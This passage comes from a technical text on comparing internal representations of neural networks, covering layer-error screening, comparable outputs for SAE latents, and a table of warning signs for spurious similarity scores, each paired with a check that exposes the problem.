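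Such cases were rare in Li's experiments. A rule based on the layer error wrongly predicted only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 outcomes per setting. At layer 6, calculating the layer error took about a hundredth of a second per pair, and the full test took about a second, so it makes sense to screen all pairs by layer error and then run the full test on those that matter.

The two networks' outputs must also be comparable, for instance as probabilities for the same words. Murphy and Brostow's steering experiments meet this condition, and similar comparisons for individual SAE latents would be valuable.

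### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Check that exposes the problem |
|---|---|
| The score comes from the inputs used for fitting | Recalculate it on unseen documents or images |
| Matched latents fire only a few times | Count the inputs on which both fire, and repeat the match on new data |
| Only the highest canonical correlation appears | Apply CCA to random coordinates, as in *Rewriting or Reweighting?* |
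| The score is the best of many layer pairs | Repeat the whole search on shuffled pairs, or choose the layers in advance |
| Neighbouring rows resemble each other | Shift whole sequences instead of shuffling single rows |
| The random baseline is close to its maximum | Standardise the coordinates and calculate the baseline again |
| Untrained networks were never compared | Run the same procedure on networks with random weights |
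| A few unusual categories produce most of the similarity, as in an early result that Gabriel and colleagues withdrew | Leave those categories out |
| Retrieval uses only a few dozen candidates | Add thousands more, including close alternatives |
| Individual units match well in a layer with one dominant direction | Rotate one network at random and match again |
| A transport plan gives exact percentages for rare latents | Resample the documents and calculate confidence intervals |
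| The study reports only pairs that passed a filter | Report the share that passed, and the score for all pairs |
| Decoder cosine is the only evidence for a match | Compare what the latents add to the layer, then remove each and compare the outputs |
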